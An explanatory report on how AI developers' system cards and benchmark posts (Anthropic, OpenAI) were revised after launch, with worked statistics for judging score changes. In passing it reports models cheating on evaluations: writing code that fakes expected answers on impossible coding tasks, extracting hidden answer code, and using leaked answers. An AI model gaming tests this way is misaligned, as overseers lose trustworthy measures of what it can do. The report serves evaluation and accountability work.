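The other listed changes were less significant. In Section 5.3.2, Anthropic had warned that even Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test of whether a model can carry out a secret task unnoticed, didn't perfectly represent the situations it was worried about. It broadened the warning to cover its evaluations in general. In the passage about monitoring, it described more precisely what it had tested, without changing the results or conclusion. The changelog describes both edits accurately.

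Anthropic removed a duplicate footnote, which shifted the numbering by one from note 17 onward, but it didn't update a reference in Section 5.5.2.4. That reference used to lead to a statement that Anthropic had redacted some content to protect its intellectual property. It now leads to an unrelated note about experiments, so readers of that passage are no longer told about the redaction. This looks like an accident, and a comparison that ignored footnotes would have missed it.

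The revision also affected citations by page number, because much of the later text moved down by a page. According to the contents pages, Section 10 started on page 57 in the first version, but page 57 is part of Section 9 in the second.

The changelog accurately describes the changes it lists and names every section that Anthropic reworded, but it leaves out the weaker expected result, the limit on the forecast and the footnote changes. The word "clarify" also understates the change, since nothing in the original sentences suggested the narrower meaning. Anthropic's rating of the present risk stayed the same, but the revision was material for anyone who wanted to know how confident the company was about future models. The changelog doesn't include the old wording, so only a reader with the April 7 file could have found these omissions.

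An entry that quotes both the old and new wording, like Anthropic's on the token limit in the Opus 4.8 card, is much easier to check. A reader can search for each phrase in the matching saved copy in a minute.

### What a comparison can't show

Readers can't tell from two saved copies why a developer made a change. Anthropic may have become less confident between April 7 and April 10, or someone may have noticed that the writers had promised more in the introduction than they intended. The unlisted changes to Sections 1 and 10.2 made the report more cautious, so they don't look like an attempt to make the model seem safer, but this is a guess about motive based on the effect of the changes.

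A comparison also misses any text that was added and then removed between the two copies. If a developer added a sentence on Monday morning and deleted it that afternoon, copies from Sunday and Tuesday would be identical. Even a daily tracker could miss it. Saving more copies makes this less likely, particularly in the first two days after publication, when Anthropic made about half of its listed changes.

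A text comparison also won't detect changes to a chart stored as a picture, such as a new label or a taller bar. It could have missed the corrected model names on charts in Anthropic's Fable 5 card, or the chart that Anthropic replaced in its Opus 4.5 card. Without the changelogs, a reader would have had to compare the old and new pages by eye to find these corrections.

Comparing two saved copies can't reveal a mistake that is in both. The text of the *Alignment Risk Update* refers to Tables 5.5.2.2.A and 5.5.2.2.B, but both tables are labeled 5.5.2.2.A. Anthropic left this error in place on April 10, so it appears in both copies.

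## Finding which version of a model was tested: the o1 system card

When OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, it published a system card that didn't list the checkpoints it had tested. It added a section listing them two weeks later. Until then, readers had to guess which results described the model they were using, and some guessed wrong.

### What the card contained at launch

OpenAI had offered an early version of the model, o1-preview, since September 2024. Both versions write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the launch PDF, OpenAI wrote that its tests applied to the "full family of o1 models" and that figures for the model in actual use could vary slightly. A reader could fairly conclude that OpenAI had tested the released model and that any differences in the figures would be noise.

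Two sentences deeper in the PDF, however, disclose that some results weren't for the finished model. On page 13, OpenAI mentions that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". On page 15, OpenAI describes the model in its Preparedness evaluations as "near-final". It uses these evaluations to test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and to decide whether it may release a model. Few people would look in either place, and the launch card didn't explain how the near-final model differed from the released one.

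The question came up because o1 did worse than o1-preview on several tests.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (medals in machine-learning contests, ten attempts) | 37% | About 24% |
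| StrongReject (resisting attempts to get around safety training; higher is safer) | 0.84 | 0.72 |

OpenAI explained the hacking results by writing that o1-preview was better at following instructions than o1. This was strange because o1 was supposed to replace o1-preview.

### How readers explained the scores

On release day Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, posted that o1 was worse than o1-preview "in many ways" by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that he wasn't sure why it hadn't made this clearer. In another thread Roon wrote that the Preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well. When someone asked why OpenAI didn't rerun the tests and revise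 the card, the answer was that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). He had drafted a review in which he refused to believe the low scores, and he rewrote it after learning about the earlier checkpoint. He mainly objected that OpenAI had published a safety report under one model's name with test results from another. He also objected to the lack of results for o1 pro, a more powerful version that was also available. He sent OpenAI a draft on December 11 and asked which parts of the card covered the released models, but had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of December 13.

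### What OpenAI added on December 19

The web version of the card has a new section, "Scope of testing", in which OpenAI lists two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and assigns each group of tests to one of them. The table compares this section with what a careful reader could have found in the launch PDF.

| Tests | Launch PDF | "Scope of testing" |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations (refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias) | Not stated | Release version |
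| Safety of the model's written reasoning | o1-preview | Release version |
| Outside testers | Several checkpoints, from October to early December | Near-final checkpoint |
| Preparedness evaluations | "Near-final" | Near-final checkpoint |
| Performance in different languages | Not stated | Release version |

The second row contains a contradiction that is still in the web version. OpenAI used another model to look for signs of deception in more than 100,000 responses, and that model flagged 0.17% of them. OpenAI calls these "o1's responses", but writes in the same passage that o1-preview produced them. Either OpenAI left old text in the chapter, or the new section is wrong about which model was tested there. The new section also oversimplifies the third row, where a single label now covers several checkpoints that outsiders tested over about two months.

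### How far OpenAI disclosed the change

A footnote to the new section gives the date OpenAI added it. This is better than a silent revision, but the footnote is easy to miss and doesn't give a reason for the addition. OpenAI left the launch date at the top of the page ("Updated: December 5, 2024") and later did the same with the GPT-5.5 card.

Another footnote warns that the card doesn't cover the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on December 17. That version had been out for two days when OpenAI first told readers which tests covered the December 5 release.

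OpenAI edited the page at least once after the date in the footnote. The first reference is a paper on deliberative alignment, a way of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI listed its access date as December 21, two days later than the footnote. The launch PDF doesn't mention deliberative alignment, but the web version refers to it in the introduction and in a rewritten summary of safeguards. No note on the page dates these changes.

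The StrongReject score for o1-preview also differs between the two versions. It is 0.84 in the PDF, well above o1's 0.72, but 0.66 on the web page, which makes o1, the newer model, look safer than o1-preview rather than less safe. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The conflicting o1-preview scores in the web version and the PDF may not be the result of a revision. The web version describes METR's full report as "forthcoming", while the PDF refers readers to the report without that word, so parts of the web text may be older than the PDF. OpenAI could have published both scores on the same day. A copy of the web page saved before December 19 could help settle this. Until someone finds one, a writer who cites the o1-preview score should specify which version it comes from.

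### Did the earlier results still apply?

OpenAI defends itself in the new section. The two checkpoints had the same base model, which is the large network produced by the first stage of training. OpenAI says the later changes were "incremental post-training improvements" that made the model better at following instructions and producing the right format. The company had determined that its earlier results still applied.

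This is convincing for some tests. Most of a model's knowledge of viruses or nuclear engineering comes from its base model, and training on formatting shouldn't add much. Some Preparedness tests also used a version without the usual safety training, because OpenAI wanted to measure the worst case. In one, outside experts worked through 34 scenarios with such a version to see whether it could help design new chemical or biological weapons. That version would have differed from the released model even if OpenAI had waited for the final checkpoint.

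The defense is weaker for tests that require a model to use software tools over many steps. A model that gives a command in the wrong format can fail a task it could otherwise do. OpenAI had blamed weaker instruction-following for most of o1's shortfall on the hacking challenges, and then said it had improved instruction-following before release. The hacking results were therefore among the most likely to be out of date.

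METR's experience also suggests that small changes to the test setup can greatly affect results. With a simple setup, o1 seemed to do worse than an existing public model. After METR adapted the setup slightly, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR still thought around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools.

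The later system card for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI (2025) released on January 31, lists o1's score on SWE-bench Verified as 48%, up from 40.9%. The new figure covers 477 of the test's 500 problems, but this can't explain most of the increase. Even if o1 had failed all 23 missing problems, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 43%. OpenAI most likely tested a later version of o1, since it wrote that its comparison figures generally came from the latest versions of available models. This might have been the December 17 version, so the higher score doesn't prove that the December 5 release was better than the near-final checkpoint.

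OpenAI rated o1's hacking risk "low". It gave o3-mini the same rating, even though o3-mini did much better on a slightly updated set of the same challenges, scoring 61% at high-school level and 21% at each of the higher levels. The released o1 could therefore have been considerably better at hacking than the near-final checkpoint and still have been rated "low".

The rating for autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act and improve itself without human help, is harder to defend. OpenAI rated o1 "low" and o3-mini "medium", partly because of o3-mini's performance on SWE-bench Verified. But when both models were tested with the same basic software, o1 scored 48% and o3-mini 39%. o3-mini reached 61% with OpenAI's own tools, and the card has no such result for o1. These figures suggest that o1 was closer to a "medium" rating than readers of its own card would have thought, though they don't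 prove that it deserved one.

A higher autonomy rating wouldn't have stopped the release, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated "medium" and o1 already had that rating overall. The same practice would be much more dangerous with a model close to "high", since the rules barred release at that level. In his review, Mowshowitz doubted that o1 was a "high" model but thought the same combination of mistakes could lead OpenAI to release one by accident.

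### What Mowshowitz got right and wrong

The December 19 section confirmed his main claim about the Preparedness tests, which mattered most to the decision to release o1. He was also right that the card didn't cover o1 pro, since neither of the two listed checkpoints is described as that version. And he was right to complain about the communication, because OpenAI knew which checkpoints it had used and could have told readers in a few sentences.

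But the title of Mowshowitz's post is too broad, because OpenAI says the safety evaluations did use the release version. He wrote that o1 showed no improvement over o1-preview on the refusal tests "because they did not test o1", and he hoped that the real o1 had reversed the drop on StrongReject. If OpenAI's account is correct, the real o1 was the model that scored 0.72, and he explained away results that applied to the released product.

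He made the opposite mistake with METR's results. They looked impressive, so he assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although the launch card described the model METR tested as an earlier checkpoint. In both cases he inferred the version from the score, assuming that poor results came from an older model and good results from the new one. Anyone who uses this method will miss cases where the new model really is worse, though it is tempting when a developer doesn't give the version.

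The card disclosed that the results were out of date, in the sentence on page 15 about a "near-final" model. Mowshowitz also asked why OpenAI hadn't found time to mention this, though he quoted a passage from lower down the same page. He went too far when he called the hacking results "completely obsolete" and wrote that readers could learn nothing from them. A test of a closely related checkpoint is still evidence about the released model, though with a wider margin of error.

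He did mark several of his claims as guesses, and he had asked OpenAI before publishing. He could not have made most of his errors if the December 19 section had been in the card on December 5. Outsiders still have to take that section on trust, because they can't rerun the tests on a checkpoint that OpenAI never released.

### What later cards disclose

The o3-mini card has a "Scope of testing" section near the front. The section was probably there from the start, because a copy saved in October 2025 still has the launch date on its cover and no note of a revision. The section lists a near-final checkpoint and the launched one. The near-final checkpoint was used for red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and for two persuasion tests with human judges. OpenAI wrote that all its other evaluations used the final model.

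This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a company can repeat an automated test on a new checkpoint fairly quickly but would have to bring back dozens of people to repeat a human study. It also weakens Roon's argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to do better, since the company did better eight weeks later. OpenAI also repeated the version in the descriptions of both persuasion tests, which helps readers who go straight to a result.

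In the section at the front, OpenAI incorrectly wrote that only the red teaming and persuasion results were exceptions. o3-mini's best score on SWE-bench Verified, 61% with OpenAI's own tools, came from a "non-final checkpoint" that differed slightly from the launch candidate. OpenAI disclosed this beside the test instead, so a reader who wants to cite an important score should check both places.

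OpenAI also copied o1's scores on the hacking challenges from the o1 card into the later o3-mini card "for reference only". The scores came from the near-final checkpoint, but the o3-mini card labels them only "o1".

The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini includes version information in its descriptions of particular tests. To test how the models handled images, OpenAI gave red teamers several checkpoints of each model and combined the results, so readers can't tell whether the last checkpoint was safer than the first. Outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but OpenAI wrote that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints.

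In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the figures it publishes at a model's launch are for the version it evaluated at that time. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic states that results are for the final checkpoint unless the card specifies otherwise, so readers don't have to match each test to a list. But this rule works only if staff mark every exception, and Anthropic has had to correct the model version in several other cards.

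### Questions to ask of any card

The best place to find out which checkpoint produced a result is the card's section on the scope of testing, followed by the description of the test itself and its footnotes. Words such as "near-final", "early version" and "launch candidate" all mean that the model might differ from the released one. If the card doesn't identify the version, a reader should write that it is unknown instead of inferring it from the score. The versions of older models in a comparison are also worth checking. In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that its o1-preview results came from the final version of that model, so the Preparedness tests compared a finished model with an unfinished one.

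Readers need to know which settings the developer used as well as the name of the checkpoint, because the same model can behave differently with other tools or safeguards. In the Astra card, OpenAI ran its tests on difficult conversations without the extra safeguards used in its products, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. The two sets of scores therefore describe different setups. A chart can also mix two versions of a model. For one set of tasks in the o1 card, OpenAI tested versions with and without safety training and plotted whichever version's score was higher under the single name "o1".

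**Which tests did the developer repeat on the released model?** The o1 card attributes all its Preparedness results to the near-final checkpoint, although it also says OpenAI tested the model throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch", which suggests that the tests were repeated on the finished model. A developer that reuses earlier results should list what changed in the model afterward and explain why the changes couldn't affect each test. If the only explanation is that the changes were small, the results for tool use and other long tasks deserve the most doubt.

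## Judging benchmark figures changed after launch

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI changed its results for five benchmarks in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, about three hours after first publishing them. By September 5 it had changed most of them back. A reader who finds a change like this has to work out what caused it and whether it affects any comparison between models.

### How the Astra figures moved

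OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and put it back online later that afternoon. Forlini compared the copies in the Internet Archive. The hallucination rate was the same in the first five copies, the last from 3:11 p.m. The sixth copy, from about 5:20 p.m., had new results for five tests. The last column of the table combines what Forlini saw on September 4 with what the post contained on September 5.

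| Test and model | First copy (2:23 p.m.) | Middle copy (about 5:20 p.m.) | September 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
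| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, then 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the OpenAI model that Astra replaced. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Terminal-Bench is a coding test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built the June–August version itself, using recent flaws because models might have seen older ones in training.

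Many people couldn't open the post until late afternoon, so most launch-day readers probably saw the middle column. It included the two changes that favored Astra most. Astra's published hallucination rate had halved, and Fable 5.1's mathematics score had dropped almost ten points. Fable 5.1 had also fallen behind Sol, so for a while Anthropic's newest model looked worse at mathematics than OpenAI's old one.

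Eight figures changed between the first and middle copies. Four of the changes made Astra look better or a competing or older model look worse, and the other four raised the results of Sol or a Claude model. This even split doesn't support the conclusion in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, that the pattern "runs mostly one way". By September 5 the large changes in Astra's favor were gone. Compared with the first copy, Astra was up 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench, while the two Claude models were still up 1.5 and 1.9 points on HealthBench Professional.

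The 83% for Fable 5.1 on September 4 is uncertain. Either OpenAI changed that score three times in two days, or Forlini mixed it up with Sol's, which was also 83%. TNW repeats the figure but took it from Forlini, so it doesn't help settle the question.

The language of a copy matters as well as its date. The Spanish version of the post from September 10 gives the older Claude Fable 5 a FrontierMath score of 90.2%, while the English copy from September 5 gives 87.8%. OpenAI may have updated the score in between, or the two versions may have shown different scores at the same time. Other edits were harmless, such as adding Microsoft's service to the list of places where developers could get the model, which at launch named only OpenAI's own service and Amazon's.

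### What OpenAI and outside researchers said

A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI had made "fixes" so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. The company also said that noise of a few percentage points is normal. It gave a specific reason for only one of the changes, Sol's score on ExploitBench. OpenAI first blamed the withdrawal of the post on a bug in its publishing system, then on an internet outage. Finally, it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

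Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who had criticized the Astra system card, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They said a company could do this very quickly and that it would be good for marketing. Meta faced a similar suspicion in 2025. It denied that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

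The archived copies don't prove that OpenAI did anything similar. A company trying only to flatter its own model would have had little reason to raise Anthropic's HealthBench scores or restore Astra's higher hallucination rate. But OpenAI didn't explain why the rate had halved, and it restored some of the figures only around the time a journalist started asking about them, or later. If OpenAI had explained each change, as Chen of Snorkel AI wanted companies to do, most of the speculation would have been unnecessary.

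### Could the change be chance?

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Its standard error measures how far it would typically vary by chance if the model took a similar test with new questions. For a test with right-or-wrong answers, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. BrowseComp, a web-search test, has 1,266 questions, so a score of 84% has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,266), or about 1.03 percentage points. The score should be within two standard errors of the model's true rate about 95% of the time, so a difference of less than a point between two models on this test is little evidence that either is better.

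The standard error is smaller for scores near 0% or 100%. On a test with 500 questions, it is 2.2 points for a score of 50% but 0.9 points for a score of 4.2%. OpenAI's phrase "few percentage points" is therefore too loose for a hallucination rate. A two-point change halved Astra's error rate, though it would be minor for a model that gets half the answers wrong.

To compare two runs with separate samples of questions, a reader adds the two variances, p × (1 − p) / n, and takes the square root. At the usual 95% level, a difference has to be more than 1.96 times the result to count as larger than chance. For the fall in Astra's hallucination rate, the calculation is:

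1. The variances are 0.042 × 0.958 / n and 0.02 × 0.98 / n, which add up to 0.0598 / n.
2. The difference between the two rates is 0.022.
3. The difference is larger than chance if 0.022 is greater than 1.96 × √(0.0598 / n).
4. Solving for n gives about 475 questions in each run.

OpenAI didn't publish how many questions the test had, as Reuel and Hardy pointed out, so nobody outside the company can finish the check. The fall could easily have been chance if there were 200 questions, but something else must have changed if there were 2,000. The table applies the same calculation to other changes in the post.

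| Change | Questions needed in each run |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, 87.8% to 78% | About 112 |
| Astra's hallucination rate, 4.2% to 2% | About 475 |
| Sol's hallucination rate, 12.2% to 9.4% | About 940 |
| Astra on Terminal-Bench, 57.7% to 57.9% | About 470,000 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 has far fewer than the 112 questions it would need. The scores in the post all fit a test with 41 problems, since 97.6% is 40 out of 41, 87.8% is 36 and 78% is 32. Fable 5.1's drop was therefore probably four problems, and Sol moved ahead of it by one problem. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a single answer can change a ranking on this test.

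The formula assumes that each run used its own random sample of questions. If OpenAI used the same questions twice, the results should vary less, because a hard question is hard both times, and fewer than 475 questions could be enough to detect a real change. The formula also doesn't suit HealthBench, where graders award partial credit, or tests that average repeated attempts at the same task. OpenAI's version of ExploitBench has only 20 flaws, and 5.5% of 20 isn't a whole number, so the company must have averaged several attempts at each. Ten attempts per flaw would fit, with 11 successes out of 200, but those 200 attempts would be weaker evidence than single attempts at 200 different flaws.

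Another reason to doubt that chance explains the hallucination figures is that the rates for both models fell together, to 2% and 9.4%, and then returned to 4.2% and 12.2%. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce both earlier numbers exactly. OpenAI more likely restored the old results, which suggests that the lower figures came from a different setup or a mistake.

Choosing the best of several results biases the score upward, and the standard error doesn't account for this. OpenAI discloses in a note under the launch post's tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tested different amounts of reasoning and reported the best score. If five settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. This makes small leads even less reliable.

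### Reruns and regrading

Chance can explain a new figure only if the developer ran the test again, because a rerun gives new answers. If the developer only regrades the old answers, there is no new sampling noise, so even a tiny change comes from the grading. A figure can also change because the developer changed the settings, such as a time limit, or found that it had published the wrong number.

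In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check for cheating. The test has 1,266 questions, so those scores correspond to 1,063 and 1,060 correct answers, which matches the three answers Anthropic reported marking wrong. This arithmetic takes a minute and works for any test with a known number of questions. If a score doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers, the developer may have averaged several runs or left out some questions.

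The correction is less than a quarter of the standard error, so it should hardly change a reader's view of the model. Anthropic was still right to make it, because the company knew that those three answers had come from unintended methods.

Anthropic treated the multi-agent score, for which several agents work together, more generously than the single-agent score. The new check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, again by three answers. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did with the flagged single-agent answers, the score would have been 85.94%. Giving the model a second try is reasonable, because it might have found the answer without the leak, but it means Anthropic corrected the two scores by different rules.

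The same kind of check found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so three answers are worth about 0.12 percentage points, which is consistent with the change.

Regrading can matter much more if a model cheats often. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with that setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so when it later used Sol as a baseline for Astra, it knew that at least some of Sol's scores could depend on grading rules.

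OpenAI may also have regraded the Claude answers on HealthBench Professional. It says in a footnote in the September 5 copy that it tested the Claude models itself and graded their answers with GPT-5.4, although Forlini writes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards. When Fable 5.1's safeguards refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5. A change in the grading or in the treatment of refusals could have raised the scores, but OpenAI didn't say why they changed.

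### Changed settings

OpenAI gave two accounts of Sol's ExploitBench score. On September 4 it told Forlini that it might return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. By September 5 it had restored the 5.5%, with a footnote calling that score "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark". A turn is one step in the model's work, and according to the footnote, customers using the highest reasoning setting wouldn't face this limit. The first account implies that 5.5% is the fairer description of what customers get, but the footnote implies that it is too low.

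Astra's 39% is seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one, so the choice between them affects how much Astra seems to have improved. OpenAI handled this change better than the others, because the footnote includes both scores and a reason. The footnote should also have mentioned that the main table had shown 11.5% for at least a day.

Test settings can also make an unchanged figure more misleading than a revised one. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% in the published post. The harness had a far larger effect than that 1.3-point change. According to TNW, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, got 99.9% with OpenAI's harness but 62.7% with its own standard one. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored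 96.7% even with its reasoning turned off.

The launch post puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it used its own harness for Astra, but doesn't mention that Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW admits that it repeated the comparison in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. A comparison can be unfair even when both figures are correct, so a reader should check the settings for every model in a row before comparing their scores.

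### Plain errors and incomplete corrections

OpenAI showed incorrect charts in its livestream launching GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In a chart of coding scores, a bar labeled 52.8% was taller than one labeled 69.1%, while the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height. Another chart gave GPT-5 a rate of 50% on a test of deception in coding, but the launch post gave 16.5%. Viewers noticed because the bars didn't match their labels. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the chart mistake the same day and said the charts in the post were correct.

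Anthropic's error in the card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was much harder to spot. The "impossible tasks" were coding tasks that a model couldn't complete honestly, for example because of an undisclosed bug in the test. Anthropic measured how often each model cheated, such as by writing code that produced the expected answer without solving the problem. It then repeated the test with a prompt telling the model not to cheat. The table compares the May 2025 card with the September 2 revision.

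| Model | Cheating without the prompt: May | September | Cheating with the prompt: May | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

Anthropic explains in a footnote that the results without the prompt changed because it had increased the sample. It calls these changes "minor", although Sonnet 4's rate rose by six points. By contrast, it attributes the change in Opus 4's result with the prompt to an error. A difference as large as that between 5% and 19% would exceed chance even with only about 40 tasks in each run.

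The correction reversed the main comparison. In May, Opus 4 seemed to follow the instruction better than Sonnet 4, but the new figures show Sonnet 4 cheating less. Anthropic didn't update the caption under the table, which still says that Opus 4 performed best with the prompt and may be "more steerable" than Sonnet 4. The caption also says the prompt reduced cheating by more than nine times for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. With the corrected figures, the reductions are about 2.7 times for Opus 4 (51 / 19) and 7.3 times for Sonnet 4 (51 / 7).

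The correct numbers had been available since August 5 in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1. The caption there says Sonnet 4 was the least prone to cheating in every category. That is right for the impossible tasks but wrong for one of the other columns, where Opus 4.1 cheated 10% of the time and Sonnet 4 13%. Anyone citing these results should use the numbers in the table rather than either caption.

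In a footnote to the addendum, Anthropic also says the Claude 4 card showed incorrect scores for two of the five criteria in a test of evading DNA synthesis screening, which is meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. Anthropic included a corrected chart and found that its models were still far from reliably meeting those two criteria. But the card's September 2 changelog entry mentions only the impossible tasks, even though an error in a weapons-related test is at least as important. Until Anthropic lists the correction there, people using the card need to read the addendum too.

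### Correct scores with wrong descriptions

A developer sometimes has to correct the description of a test without changing the score. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. In fact, the training mixture included the public test puzzles. The first version also had a chart of scores on those test puzzles, so readers could have mistaken the scores for results on puzzles the model hadn't trained on.

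This was a serious error, because a high score on puzzles the model had practiced could reflect memory as well as reasoning. On the day of release, Anthropic corrected the text and replaced the chart with scores on a "semi-private" set that it hadn't used for training. The ARC Prize Foundation had reported these scores, which makes them much better evidence. But the changelog entry also says that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, which is hard to reconcile with the original chart. Anthropic may have meant the numbers in the text. The entry doesn't include the old scores, so readers can't tell from it how much the practice helped.

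Anthropic also corrected a less serious error in the Fable 5 card, which had described a change to BenchCAD's grading prematurely. The scores did not need to change, but anyone who tried to reproduce them using the grading described in the card might have got a different result and blamed the model.

Grading details also affect comparisons with other companies' models. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI gives BenchCAD scores of 95.9% for Astra, 84.3% for Fable 5.1 and 67.5% for Fable 5. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, which Anthropic describes in the Fable 5.1 card. There is no such note for Astra, so part of its lead could come from differences in the test rather than the model. Anyone using the comparison would need to know whether OpenAI made the same modifications, and a saved copy of the launch post doesn't include that information.

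## Judging changed statements about risk, safeguards and commitments

When a developer changes a benchmark score, readers can at least subtract the old score from the new one. They need another way to decide which changes matter in statements about a model's risks, its safeguards or the developer's commitments, where one added word can change the meaning.

### A test for material changes

A change to such a statement is material if the old wording would have supported a different view of the risk, the safeguards or what the developer had promised. To check this, a reader can write down what a reasonable person could conclude from each version and compare the two. It helps to have a decision in mind, such as whether to let employees use the model or to accuse the company of breaking its word. If the two versions could lead to different decisions, the change is material.

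Whether a change is material doesn't depend on the developer's motive, since correcting an honest mistake can be a material change. It also doesn't depend on whether the new text makes the model look safer or more dangerous, or whether the developer disclosed the change.

METR, the nonprofit that evaluated o1, applies a similar standard to its own work. After reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic made changes that "materially affect our opinions".

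The table gives the result of the test for eight changes.

| Statement | Before | After | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment risk in the Fable 5 card's summary | "Low" | "Very low" | Yes, for people who read only the summary |
| Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development | Hidden from users | Visible to users | Yes |
| Promise of sabotage reports, as described in the Opus 4.6 card | "All future models" | "All future frontier models" | Yes |
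| Training on the model's reasoning, in Section 6.5 of the Opus 4.5 card | No assurance | An assurance that Anthropic still avoided it | Yes |
| Quotation in the Mythos Preview card | Credited to the wrong model | Removed | Probably not |
| Outside findings on Mythos Preview's welfare | Outdated | Updated | Unclear |
| OpenAI's reason for keeping its deep research model out of the API | Linked to persuasion risk | Not linked | Yes |
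| Definition of the next safety level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Due by a stated point | No such deadline | Yes |

A determined reader can find a new meaning in almost any edit, so the test works only if both readings are reasonable. A reasonable reading normally takes the rest of the document into account. But many people will read only the summary of a 319-page card, so an error on page 3 can still mislead them even if page 52 is correct.

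### "Low" and "very low"

For example, Anthropic treats the two ratings in the correction to Fable 5's alignment risk as different levels, though both sound reassuring. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk "low rather than very low", saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

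The error in June would have hidden this increase. A reader comparing the summary in the June 11 version of the Fable 5 card with the September summary would have seen "low" in both and concluded that Anthropic's view had not changed. The June 11 version also conflicts with the July card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". The correction was therefore material, even though Anthropic had changed only its summary and not its judgment.

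A careful reader could have spotted the mistake without the changelog. In the June 11 summary, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk is low, but its previous assessments had rated the risk "very low". The mistake may have happened because Anthropic also uses "low" as a general term. In the Mythos Preview card, it concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" and then rated two individual risks "very low".

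Even the corrected summary is less informative than the body of the card. In Section 2.4, Anthropic rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The summary leaves out the comparison with earlier models, so people who read only the summary learn the level of risk but not that it has risen.

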